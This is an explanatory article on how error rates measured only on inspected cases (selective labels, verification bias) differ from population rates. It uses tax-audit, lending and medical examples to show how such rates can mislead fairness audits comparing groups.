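# Error rates measured only on inspected cases, and their effect on fairness audits

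## What is an error rate measured on inspected cases, and where does it occur?

An error rate is how often a system classifies cases incorrectly. Computing it requires the true answer for each case, which institutions often lack. A tax authority learns whether a return was correct by auditing it, a lender learns whether an applicant repays by granting the loan, and a doctor learns whether a patient has cancer from a biopsy. Error rates computed from such records describe only the inspected cases, those whose outcome became known because someone acted on them. These rates can differ greatly from the error rates across all the cases the system scores. The difference matters for fairness audits, which compare error rates between groups of people, because institutions often inspect some groups more than others.

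Tax enforcement is one example. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models since the 1970s to pick out returns that probably understate the tax due. The agency audited about 1% of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016, so for the rest it has a model's prediction but no audit result.

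### A table with hidden cells

Take an invented agency that receives 10,000 returns. Write Y = 1 if a return in truth understates the tax and Y = 0 if it does not, and Ŷ = 1 if the algorithm flags it. Someone who knew everything could fill in this table:

| | Understates tax (Y = 1) | Correct (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
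| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is the share of understated returns that the algorithm flags: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = 600/1,000, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR), equal to one minus specificity, is the share of correct returns that it flags: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = 900/9,000, or 10%. Both rates are calculated within a column of the table. Precision is calculated within the top row and is the share of flagged returns that are understated: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) = 600/1,500, or 40%. The FPR is easily confused with the share of flags that are false alarms, which is 60% at this agency.

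Now let the agency audit a third of the flagged returns and one in a hundred of the others, drawn at random within each pile. Write D = 1 for a return that it audits and D = 0 for one that it leaves alone. The table splits in two:

| | Audited, Y = 1 | Audited, Y = 0 | Not audited, Y = 1 | Not audited, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 | 400 (unseen) | 600 (unseen) |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 396 (unseen) | 8,019 (unseen) |

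The agency never sees the four cells on the right. It knows their row totals, 1,000 flagged and 8,415 unflagged returns without an audit, but not how many of the 1,000 understate tax (call it u) or how many of the 8,415 do (call it v). The population TPR is (200 + u) / (204 + u + v), and the 585 completed audits can't determine u or v, however carefully they are done. Most of the uncertainty in the TPR comes from v. If one more in every hundred of the unflagged, unaudited returns understated tax, v would rise by 84 and the TPR would drop from 60% to about 55%, without any change in the agency's records.

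An inspected-case error rate adds D = 1 to the condition. The inspected-case TPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, D = 1), here 200/204 or 98%, and the inspected-case FPR is 300/381 or 79%, against population rates of 60% and 10%. The inspected-case version of precision is the hit rate, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, D = 1). Here it is 200/500, which matches the true 40% only because this agency chose at random among its flagged returns, as real agencies rarely do. The inspection ratio measures how unevenly inspections fall on flagged and unflagged cases. It is the chance that a flagged case is inspected divided by the chance for an unflagged case with the same true outcome. In the example it is 33 for both understated and correct returns.

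The system that flags cases need not be the one that selects them for inspection. An auditor may want to test a new algorithm on old records, in which human officials, an earlier model or fixed rules decided whom to inspect. Black and colleagues note that the IRS also uses rules and tips to select returns for audit. The table has the same hidden cells in every such case, but the inspected cases are spread differently over its two rows.

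### When suspicion leads to observation, and when trust does

In tax audits, police searches and medical tests, an official or a doctor looks more closely at a case because something seems wrong, so the outcomes of flagged cases tend to be known, while those of most unflagged cases are not. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer among men below it.

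Lending and bail work the other way round, because outcomes are observed only for people who were trusted. A bank sees whether people default only if it has lent to them, and a court sees whether defendants fail to appear only if a judge has released them. Here Y = 1 means default or failure to appear, Ŷ = 1 means a prediction of it, and D = 1 means approval or release. The flagged row (Ŷ = 1) is now the one with few observed outcomes. A lender that refuses every applicant its model flags has no inspected cases in that row.

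Some missing outcomes also exist without being observed, while others never occur. A tax return is understated whether or not anyone inspects it, and a tumour is there before the biopsy. A refused loan applicant has neither repaid nor defaulted, so the auditor needs to know what would have happened under another decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) separates labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that arise only on acceptance, and its mathematical framework can handle both. Even so, "would have defaulted" has no definite meaning until the loan is specified. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out a similar difficulty with bail, where a judge decides both whether to set bail and how much, and a defendant's behaviour after release may depend on the terms.

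Some institutions fall between these settings. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Staff "screen in" calls for investigation based on suspicion. The outcome the researchers used, however, was itself an action by the authorities, the child's official placement outside the home within 730 days. The missing outcome for a screened-out child is therefore at least partly counterfactual, even though cases are selected for observation based on suspicion.

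How much an auditor can learn about uninspected cases depends on why nobody inspected them. If inspection (D) is unrelated to the true outcome (Y) among cases with the same recorded features (X), such as income, age or earlier convictions, statisticians call the outcomes missing at random. This is written Y ⊥ D | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption fails under unobserved confounding, when inspectors act on information that is related to the outcome but missing from the data. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the example of a doctor, who may order a test because the patient looks ill or is in pain. A separate condition, called overlap or positivity, requires that every kind of case has some chance of inspection, or P(D = 1 | X) > 0. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that it often holds where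 humans decide whom to inspect. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no record exists of how such defendants behave when free.

### Missing outcomes, wrong outcomes and small samples

A missing outcome is a blank entry, while a wrong outcome, or label error, is an entry that does not match the truth, as when an examiner overlooks offshore income or a pathologist misreads tissue. The two need different remedies. The IRS also runs random audits, about 71,900 for 2010 to 2014, and Black and colleagues used them because random choice avoids the selection in the agency's ordinary audits. However, they cite earlier research which found that these audits under-record evasion by people with high incomes. Random selection supplied the missing outcomes for a representative sample but did not correct errors made during the examinations.

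Recording uninspected cases as negative can introduce errors into the data. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe medical datasets in which researchers count every untested patient as healthy. They call the result "disparate censorship" when testing rates differ between groups, and cite evidence that doctors under-test women for cardiovascular disease. If the invented tax agency recorded all 9,415 unaudited returns as correct, its apparent TPR would stay at 98%, because the list of known offenders would not change. Its apparent FPR would fall from 79% on audited cases alone to about 13% (1,300/9,796). That is close to the true 10% only because understated returns are rare in this example, and the agency would still have recorded 796 understated returns as correct.

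Researchers sometimes use a substitute outcome for uninspected cases, which makes it hard to separate the effects of missing outcomes from those of errors. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, the only patients with a definitive diagnosis. Among these patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass with an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. (AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) For untested patients, the researchers instead checked the predictions against major cardiac events within 30 days and found AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The change of outcome may explain some of the fall, since the researchers warn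 that such events are an imperfect sign of missed disease. But noise in that measure alone is unlikely to explain a reversed ranking, which the researchers attribute to how doctors chose whom to test.

Small samples are a third problem, which people often confuse with missing outcomes because the two tend to occur together. The invented agency found four understated returns among its 85 audits of unflagged ones, but another random draw might easily have produced two or seven. Cronin and Vickers studied this problem in screening, where doctors verify few patients with a normal result and fewer still prove to be ill. In a published study of a test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination, and none of those with a negative test had the disease. This gave a TPR of 100% even after a correction for selective verification. If the examination had found the disease in one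 woman with a negative test, the TPR would have fallen to 70%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, with 5,000 patients of whom 10% were verified, corrected AUCs averaged 0.758, close to the true value of 0.750, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, so the corrected AUC from any one study was unreliable.

Collecting more data of the same kind solves a shortage of data but does not correct selection bias. The IRS made about 791,900 ordinary audits for 2014 alone, eleven times the number of random audits in the five-year sample, but only the random audits can represent all taxpayers.

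### Equal error rates between groups

Two fairness criteria recur throughout work on this problem, and both come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write A for a person's group, with a and b as two groups. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in each:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equalized odds requires this and an equal FPR across groups, so the equation must also hold with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Together, these conditions mean that among people with the same true outcome, being flagged is independent of group membership (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y).

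The error rate that equal opportunity constrains depends on how the outcome is coded. Hardt and colleagues use Y = 1 for the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, and their equal opportunity criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. With Y = 1 for default and Ŷ = 1 for a flag, as above, the same criterion requires equal false positive rates. Equalized odds is the same under either coding.

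Hardt and colleagues assumed that the auditor has the true outcome for the people under study, but their formulas don't specify who those people are. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, added the population to the definition, so that a rule satisfies equalized odds with respect to an event E if Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, E. A rule can satisfy this criterion when E is "the bank approved the loan" but fail it when E is "the person applied." Kallus and Zhou hold that the criterion that matters is the one for the population on which the rule will be used.

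The choice matters more when institutions inspect some groups more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selects returns without knowing anyone's race. When D depends on A this strongly, the difference between the inspected-case error rate and the population error rate may not be the same in both groups.

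### One problem under several names

Several fields ran into the problem separately. In medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, and Begg and Greenes gave a formal treatment in 1983, with a correction that is still in use. This work was about the accuracy of diagnostic tests, so it dealt with sensitivity and specificity from the start. The problem is usually called verification bias, though *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also lists the names referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews of how often it occurs. Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and the other review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

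Economists also encountered this problem in the 1970s, in data where people's own choices, or an employer's, determine what gets recorded. James Heckman's selection model, published in 1976 and 1979, uses one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for its outcome. The unmeasured parts of the two equations may be correlated. If they are, observed and unobserved cases differ even when their recorded features match, which is also called unobserved confounding. Balachandar and colleagues proved that Heckman's model is a special case of their own model of medical testing.

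In credit scoring, building and testing a model only on approved applicants is called the "known good-bad" approach. The alternative, "reject inference", fills in outcomes for refused applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from approved ones. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) describe both in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* and warn that evaluating a model only on approved applicants can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

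The name "selective labels" dates from 2017, when Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*. They wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, and their method used differences between decision-makers. Machine-learning researchers quickly adopted the term. In 2024, Balachandar and colleagues listed hiring, insurance, education, welfare services, government inspections, recommender systems and wildlife protection among the areas where the problem occurs, alongside tax, credit, medicine and the courts.

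## Why do inspected-case error rates differ from population error rates?

When inspectors check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones, flagged cases make up a larger share of the records with known outcomes than of the population. This changes both the true and false positive rates, because they are the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that are flagged. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change, which is easiest to write in odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Odds of o convert back to a rate of o/(1 + o).

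### The odds identity

Consider only the cases with Y = 1, such as returns that understate the tax. The share of them that the algorithm flags and someone then inspects is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) × P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 1).

The share that the algorithm misses but someone inspects anyway is

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) × P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 1).

Dividing the upper expression by the lower one gives the odds of the inspected-case TPR:

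odds(inspected-case TPR) = odds(population TPR) × R₁, where R₁ = P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 1).

R₁ is the inspection ratio among cases with Y = 1. The same steps for cases with Y = 0 give the false positive rate:

odds(inspected-case FPR) = odds(population FPR) × R₀, where R₀ = P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) / P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 0).

These equations hold for any algorithm and any way of choosing inspections, as long as inspectors check some cases in each group. They contain only ratios of inspection rates, so the overall amount of inspection cancels out. An agency that inspects 80% of flagged cases and 5% of the others measures the same error rates, apart from chance, as one that inspects 8% and 0.5%.

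### A worked example

Take the invented tax agency again, whose algorithm flags 600 of 1,000 understated returns (a TPR of 60%) and 900 of 9,000 correct ones (an FPR of 10%). Suppose that it now audits 80% of the flagged returns and 5% of the others, choosing at random within each pile. On average it gets these results:

| | Audited, Y = 1 | Audited, Y = 0 | Audited, total | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
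| Flagged | 480 | 720 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 405 | 425 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 1,125 | 1,625 | 10,000 |

The inspected-case TPR is 480/500, or 96%, and the inspected-case FPR is 720/1,125, or 64%. Across all returns, the algorithm flags only 60% of understated returns and 10% of correct ones, so an auditor who relied on the inspected-case figures would overestimate both rates.

The identity gives the same figures. Because the agency chose returns at random within each pile, the inspection ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for both understated and correct returns. The population TPR has odds of 1.5, and multiplying by 16 gives odds of 24, or an inspected-case TPR of 96%. The population FPR has odds of 1/9, and multiplying by 16 gives odds of 16/9, or an inspected-case FPR of 64%.

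Precision stays at 40% (480/1,200) because the agency again chose at random among its flagged returns. The share of understated returns among unflagged returns is also correct, at 4.7% in both groups (20/425 and 400/8,500). The TPR and FPR are wrong because each combines flagged and unflagged returns, which the agency sampled at very different rates.

Cronin and Vickers give a medical example with a smaller ratio. In their hypothetical screening programme, doctors biopsy 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan and 40 of 400 with a normal one, so the ratio of the biopsy rates is 7.5. Among biopsied patients, the scan has a TPR of 91% and an FPR of 42%. If the choice of patients depended only on the scan, the rates for all 500 patients would be 57% and 9%. Multiplying the odds of those two rates by 7.5 and converting back to percentages gives 91% and 42%.

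With a ratio of R, the distortion in percentage points is largest when the true rate is 1/(1 + √R). At a ratio of 16, this is a true rate of 20%, which would be measured as 80%. Low false positive rates can therefore be greatly inflated, with a true FPR of 1% appearing as 14%. A true TPR of 95% can rise by at most five points.

### Which way the bias runs

A ratio above 1 inflates both rates and a ratio below 1 deflates both. This table applies several ratios to the same algorithm, again assuming the same ratio for both true outcomes:

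| Inspection ratio | Inspected-case TPR (true value 60%) | Inspected-case FPR (true value 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 1/4 | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 86% | 31% |
| 16 | 96% | 64% |

Ratios above 1 are usual where suspicion leads to inspection, as in tax audits, police searches and medicine. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list raised sensitivity and lowered specificity as the most common result in medical studies, meaning that TPR and FPR are both too high. One of their examples is headache as a sign that a stroke comes from bleeding and not from a blocked artery. Doctors can tell which it is from a brain scan, but in the 1980s they did not scan every patient, and a headache often prompted them to order a scan. A study of scanned patients would therefore have overstated both rates.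 By 2013 emergency doctors commonly scanned any patient with sudden neurological symptoms, which brought the ratio close to 1 and removed most of the bias, although headache was no better or worse as a sign of bleeding than before.

Lending produces ratios below 1. If the 10,000 cases are loan applicants and Y = 1 again means default, a bank that lends to 5% of flagged applicants and 80% of the others has a ratio of 1/16. Of its 6,875 borrowers, 350 default, and the model had flagged 30 of them, for a TPR of 9%. It had also flagged 45 of the 6,525 who repay, for an FPR of 0.7%. In the bank's records, the model therefore appears to miss most defaulters and flag almost no borrowers who repay, though its true TPR is 60% and its true FPR is 10%.

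Kallus and Zhou expect this contrast between settings wherever officials act rationally. A lender gains by approving applicants with better prospects than average, and the police gain by stopping people who are more likely than average to be carrying a weapon. They add that strong enough prejudice can break the pattern. The pattern can also fail when the audited algorithm is not the one that guided inspections, because the ratio reflects how inspectors treated the cases that the audited algorithm flags, and a new algorithm may flag cases that they tended to ignore.

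### When inspectors see only flagged cases

If an agency inspects only flagged cases, its inspected cases include no false negatives or true negatives, so the inspected-case TPR and FPR are both 100%, whatever the algorithm's quality. An agency that flagged returns by coin toss, with a true TPR and FPR of 50% each, would get the same two figures as an agency with an excellent algorithm. Only their precision would differ, because audits would find understated returns in 10% of the cases flagged by coin toss and 40% of those flagged by the algorithm described above.

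Sometimes inspecting an unflagged case is physically impossible. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans used to look for distant spread of oesophageal cancer. Doctors can take tissue from a bright spot on the scan, but when the scan shows no spot, they have no site to biopsy.

Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. The surgeon's findings determined which children had appendicitis. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without. Taken as true and false positive rates, these figures would make the pain useless as a diagnostic sign. Kohn and colleagues instead interpret them as evidence that surgeons seldom operated on children without that pain.

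Lending has the opposite extreme case. A bank that refuses everyone its model flags has only unflagged borrowers, so both measured rates are 0%. Valdrighi and colleagues proved a version of this result with the coding reversed, so that Y = 1 means a person is able to repay and acceptance is the positive decision. Their true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts. Among accepted applicants, this rate is always 100% in every group, so comparing groups on it would find no gap even if one existed among all applicants.

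### When inspectors use more than the flag

So far we have assumed that inspectors choose cases at random within each pile. Real inspectors look for signs of trouble, and if they do this well, they inspect cases with Y = 1 more often than cases with Y = 0 in the same pile. Suppose the tax agency's auditors are skilled. They read the flagged returns and audit 95% of those that understate tax and 70% of the correct ones. Among unflagged returns, they act on tips and odd figures, and audit 20% of those that understate tax and 4% of the correct ones.

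| | Audited, Y = 1 | Audited, Y = 0 | Audited, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 570 | 630 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 324 | 404 |
| Total | 650 | 954 | 1,604 |

The two inspection ratios now differ. R₁ is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and R₀ is 0.70/0.04 = 17.5. The inspected-case TPR is 570/650, or 88%, which is closer to the population rate than before because the auditors found more of the algorithm's misses. The inspected-case FPR is 630/954, or 66%, which is slightly further from the population rate than before.

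Precision is wrong too. It comes out at 570/1,200, or 47.5%, against a true 40%, and the auditors' skill accounts for the whole difference. Bayes' rule, applied along the flagged row, gives the size of this error:

odds(hit rate) = odds(precision) × P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 0).

Here 40% corresponds to odds of 2/3, and multiplying those by 0.95/0.70 gives odds of about 0.90, or 47.5%. The unflagged row is even more misleading, because understated returns make up 20% of its audited cases but only 4.7% of the whole row. The algorithm's clean results therefore look less trustworthy than they are. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026), a review of tests for thyroid nodules, expects the same two errors. In most of the studies it covers, only nodules that surgeons removed had a confirmed diagnosis, and surgeons mostly leave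 benign-looking nodules in place. The review found this to be the most frequent source of bias.

A difference between R₁ and R₀ may also explain the appendicitis figures. If the two ratios had been equal, both odds would have changed by the same factor, and the pain would be nearly as uninformative among all children as it was among those who had surgery. But a surgeon who operates on a child without the typical pain probably has other strong evidence of appendicitis, and children who have appendicitis are more likely to show such evidence. That makes R₀ larger than R₁, so the inspected cases understate how well the pain separates ill children from well ones.

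Inspectors' extra information can even reverse the apparent meaning of a recorded feature. Schubert and colleagues simulated heart patients, some of whom had a disease that leaves no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Most of these patients had another warning sign, visible to the doctors but not to the model. The simulation's settings imply that, among patients with the most normal-looking ECGs, doctors tested 81.5% of those with the hidden disease and 13.5% of the rest. Selection for testing therefore multiplied the odds of hidden disease by about six. In the version where hidden disease made up 70% of all illness, 32% of patients had it whatever their ECG looked like, but about 74% of tested patients with the most normal ECGs had it. Among patients with the most abnormal ECGs, doctors tested 90% whether or not they had the hidden disease, so its rate among those tested remained 32%.

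Among all patients, the total risk, including disease that an ECG does show, is 35% for those with the most normal ECGs and 56% for those with the most abnormal. Among tested patients, the risks are 75% and 56%. A model fitted to the tested patients would therefore rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one. In the study, such a model ranked untested patients worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.38.

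Bias can also arise without hidden information, if inspection depends on how certain the algorithm is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model whose predicted risks were exactly right. The model flagged patients with risks above 50%, which gave a TPR of 75%, an FPR of 25% and a precision of 75%. They then made outcomes visible mainly for hard cases, those with a predicted risk near 50%. Among the visible cases, TPR and precision fell to 63% and the FPR rose to 37%. When they made outcomes visible mainly for easy cases, TPR and precision rose to 85% and the FPR fell to 15%.

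In both simulations the two ratios lie on opposite sides of 1. The identity gives an R₁ of about 0.57 and an R₀ of about 1.8 when inspections concentrate on hard cases, and about 1.9 and 0.53 when they concentrate on easy ones. The algorithm makes most of its mistakes near its threshold, so concentrating on hard cases captures a disproportionate share of both misses and false alarms. This is why *Partial reference bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, warns that the direction of the error is generally difficult to predict. The usual rule in medicine, that both rates come out too high, assumes that a flag makes inspection more likely for both ill and healthy patients.

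Corbin and colleagues also showed that using a model could create this problem. They trained models to predict the results of three hospital laboratory tests, then simulated alerts advising doctors to skip a test when its result was nearly certain. Skipped tests leave no result, so the remaining records held mostly uncertain cases. The apparent AUC fell by up to 20% although the models' true accuracy had not changed. A hospital monitoring AUC might therefore have withdrawn a model that still worked as intended.

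### When inspected cases give the right answer

The inspected-case TPR equals the population TPR exactly when R₁ = 1, meaning that inspectors are as likely to reach the positives the algorithm missed as the ones it flagged. Likewise, the inspected-case FPR equals the population FPR exactly when R₀ = 1. The exceptions are population rates of 0% or 100%, which selection cannot change. Together, the two conditions mean that inspection is independent of the flag among cases with the same true outcome (D ⊥ Ŷ | Y).

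The hit rate, by contrast, equals precision exactly when inspection is unrelated to the true outcome among flagged cases. De Groot and colleagues make the same distinction for medical tests, where precision is unbiased if doctors choose whom to verify by the test result alone, and biased if other information about the patient affects the choice. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, write that precision is unbiased when outcomes are missing at random. That is correct in their setting, where the test result is the only recorded feature, but it can fail with more features. In the simulations of hard and easy cases, inspection depended only on recorded features, and precision still moved by 10 points or more.

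The condition for precision can hold when those for TPR and FPR fail badly, as in the main example, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a second tax algorithm also has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, and its flags are unrelated to the first algorithm's among returns with the same true outcome. The agency tests it on the 1,625 audits that the first algorithm's flags produced. It flags 60% of the 500 understated returns and 10% of the 1,125 correct ones, so its measured TPR and FPR are correct. But its hit rate is 300 out of about 412, or 73%, while its true precision is 40%, because understated returns are three times as common among the audited cases as among all returns.

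Corbin and colleagues simulated inspection that depended only on the true outcome. TPR and FPR stayed at their true values, but precision fell from 75% to 61% when half of the positive outcomes were missing and rose to 86% when half of the negative outcomes were missing.

All three measures are correct at once only if the inspection rate is the same in all four cells of the table. Inspecting cases at random at a single rate achieves this, as does inspecting every case. If group membership is the only thing that affects inspection, the figures within each group are still correct when inspection rates differ between groups. Kallus and Zhou proved this for the TPR, but they note that selection in practice usually depends on other features too, such as the police precinct where someone lives.

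Inspected-case error rates can be biased even when outcomes are missing at random. In the main example, the agency picked returns at random within each pile, so inspection was unrelated to the outcome once the flag was known, yet the inspected-case TPR was still 96%. The assumption makes it possible to calculate the error from recorded information. Kallus and Zhou weight each inspected case by one over its chance of inspection, which is the number of similar cases it represents. They state that the population TPR is lower than the inspected-case TPR exactly when, among inspected cases with Y = 1, the flagged ones have a lower average weight than the unflagged ones. They code the favourable outcome as 1, but the algebra is the same under either coding. In the tax example, each flagged audit represents 1.25 returns and each unflagged audit represents 20. The condition is the same as R₁ > 1,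 because the average weight in a cell is one over that cell's inspection rate.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger sample does not remove this bias, because the odds identity does not depend on the number of cases. More cases bring the measured TPR closer to 96%, but the true value is 60%. With 500 understated returns among its audits, the agency would report a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98%. With 50,000, from a population a hundred times the size, the interval would narrow to between 95.8% and 96.2%.

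The simulations by Corbin and colleagues show the same false precision. With hard cases over-represented, the measured TPR fell between 60% and 65% in 95% of runs, although the true TPR was 75%. Schubert and colleagues removed sampling error by calculating risk scores from the simulation's known probabilities, as if they had unlimited data, and the scores still reversed the ranking of untested patients.

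Inspecting a larger share of cases reduces the bias only if it brings the inspection rates for flagged and unflagged cases closer together. Suppose the tax agency audits every flagged return. To bring the measured TPR down to 65%, five points above the true rate, it would also have to audit about 81% of the unflagged returns, or nearly 6,900 of them. Auditing 5% of each group would take only 500 audits in total, a third of the number in the main example. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but it would centre on the true rate of 60%.

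## How can a fairness audit go wrong when it uses only inspected cases?

The bias in inspected-case rates cancels out of a comparison between groups only when the groups have the same inspection ratio. Otherwise, an auditor may find a gap that does not exist, miss one that does, or conclude that the wrong group is worse off.

### The gap between two groups

Taking logarithms of the odds identity turns its multiplication by the inspection ratio into an addition. Subtracting group b's equation from group a's then gives

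measured gap = true gap + log(R(a) / R(b)),

where each gap is the log-odds of the rate in group a minus the log-odds of the rate in group b, and R(a) and R(b) are the two inspection ratios. The ratio is R₁ for a comparison of TPRs and R₀ for a comparison of FPRs, so one comparison can be nearly right while the other is badly wrong.

Three cases from the invented tax agency show what the extra term can do. The logarithms are natural ones.

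| | True TPR (a, b) | Inspection ratio (a, b) | Measured TPR (a, b) | True gap | Log of R(a)/R(b) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 60%, 60% | 16, 4 | 96%, 86% | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Masking | 60%, 80% | 16, 6 | 96%, 96% | −0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Reversal | 60%, 70% | 16, 4 | 96%, 90% | −0.442 | 1.386 | 0.944 |

In the false alarm case, the algorithm treats the two groups identically, with an FPR of 10% in both. Suppose the agency audits 80% of flagged returns in each group, but 5% of unflagged returns in group a and 20% in group b, because its staff distrust group b. The measured FPR is then 64% in group a and 31% in group b. A fairness auditor would report that the algorithm flags honest taxpayers in group a about twice as often as those in group b. In fact the agency is harder on group b, auditing 2,900 of every 10,000 returns there, against 1,625 in group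 a. The additional audits in group b include many correct returns that the algorithm did not flag, which lowers the group's measured FPR.

In the masking case, the algorithm misses 40% of understated returns in group a and 20% in group b, yet it exactly satisfies equal opportunity on the inspected cases. In the reversal, the algorithm catches a larger share of understated returns in group b, but the auditor sees a larger share caught in group a. The true odds of detection are 1.56 times as high in group b as in group a, so any value of R(a)/R(b) above 1.56 reverses the apparent order. An agency that tried to close the measured gap by flagging more returns in group b would widen the true gap.

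The formula doesn't include each group's overall inspection rate. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at a higher rate. That difference would leave the log-odds gap correct if it raised the chance of audit by the same factor for flagged and unflagged returns with the same true outcome. The gap can still be wrong when overall rates are equal. If the invented agency audited 45% of flagged and 11% of unflagged returns in group b, it would audit about 16% of returns in each group, but the inspection ratios would still be 16 and about 4.

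Even equal inspection ratios preserve the gap between groups only in log-odds, but auditors usually report gaps in percentage points. With a ratio of 16 in both groups, true TPRs of 60% and 80% become 96% and 98.5% when measured on inspected cases, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 2.5. True FPRs of 1% and 2% become 14% and 25%, so a gap of one point grows to 11. An auditor who tolerates differences of up to five points would pass the algorithm on TPR, despite the true gap of 20 points, and fail it on FPR, where the true gap is only one point.

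True gaps in error rates between groups are quite normal, even for well-made models, so an auditor who attributes every measured gap to inspection may be wrong. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict as well as the available features allow. They used six simplified settings where the data represent the whole population but the groups differ in some way. Equal error rates were guaranteed in only one setting, where the groups differed solely in how common the outcome was and the model did not use group membership. If the groups differ in their features, a perfectly fitted model will generally have different TPRs and FPRs, even when the features predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has also distorted the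 data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

Training can also produce masking if the model under audit decides whose outcomes become known. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, for three fairness measures, a zero gap among accepted applicants does not imply a zero gap among all applicants. One of the measures compares the share of people in each group who can repay. A lender that trains its model to minimise this gap among accepted applicants can do so by accepting people with similar repayment prospects from both groups, whatever the prospects of those it rejects.

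### Equalising the measured rates

Many developers adjust their model to remove a measured gap. The usual method, from Hardt and colleagues, sets a separate threshold for each group so that the chosen error rates are equal. If the developer has outcomes only for inspected cases, the adjustment makes the measured gap zero. By the formula above, the true gap is then −log(R(a)/R(b)), which is zero only if the two inspection ratios are the same. Suppose a developer certifies an adjusted rule as fair because its measured FPR is 30% in both groups, but the inspection ratios are 16 in group a and 4 in group b. The population FPR is then 2.6% in group a and 9.7% in group b, so innocent people in group b are almost four times as likely to be accused.

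In 2018, Kallus and Zhou named this "residual unfairness", meaning the gap that remains in the population where a model is used, even after an adjustment has removed the gap in the data. They also examined which group it harms. They code the favourable outcome as Y = 1, so their false negatives are innocent people whom the model targets. In the coding used here, those people are false positives, and Kallus and Zhou's equal opportunity criterion requires equal FPRs.

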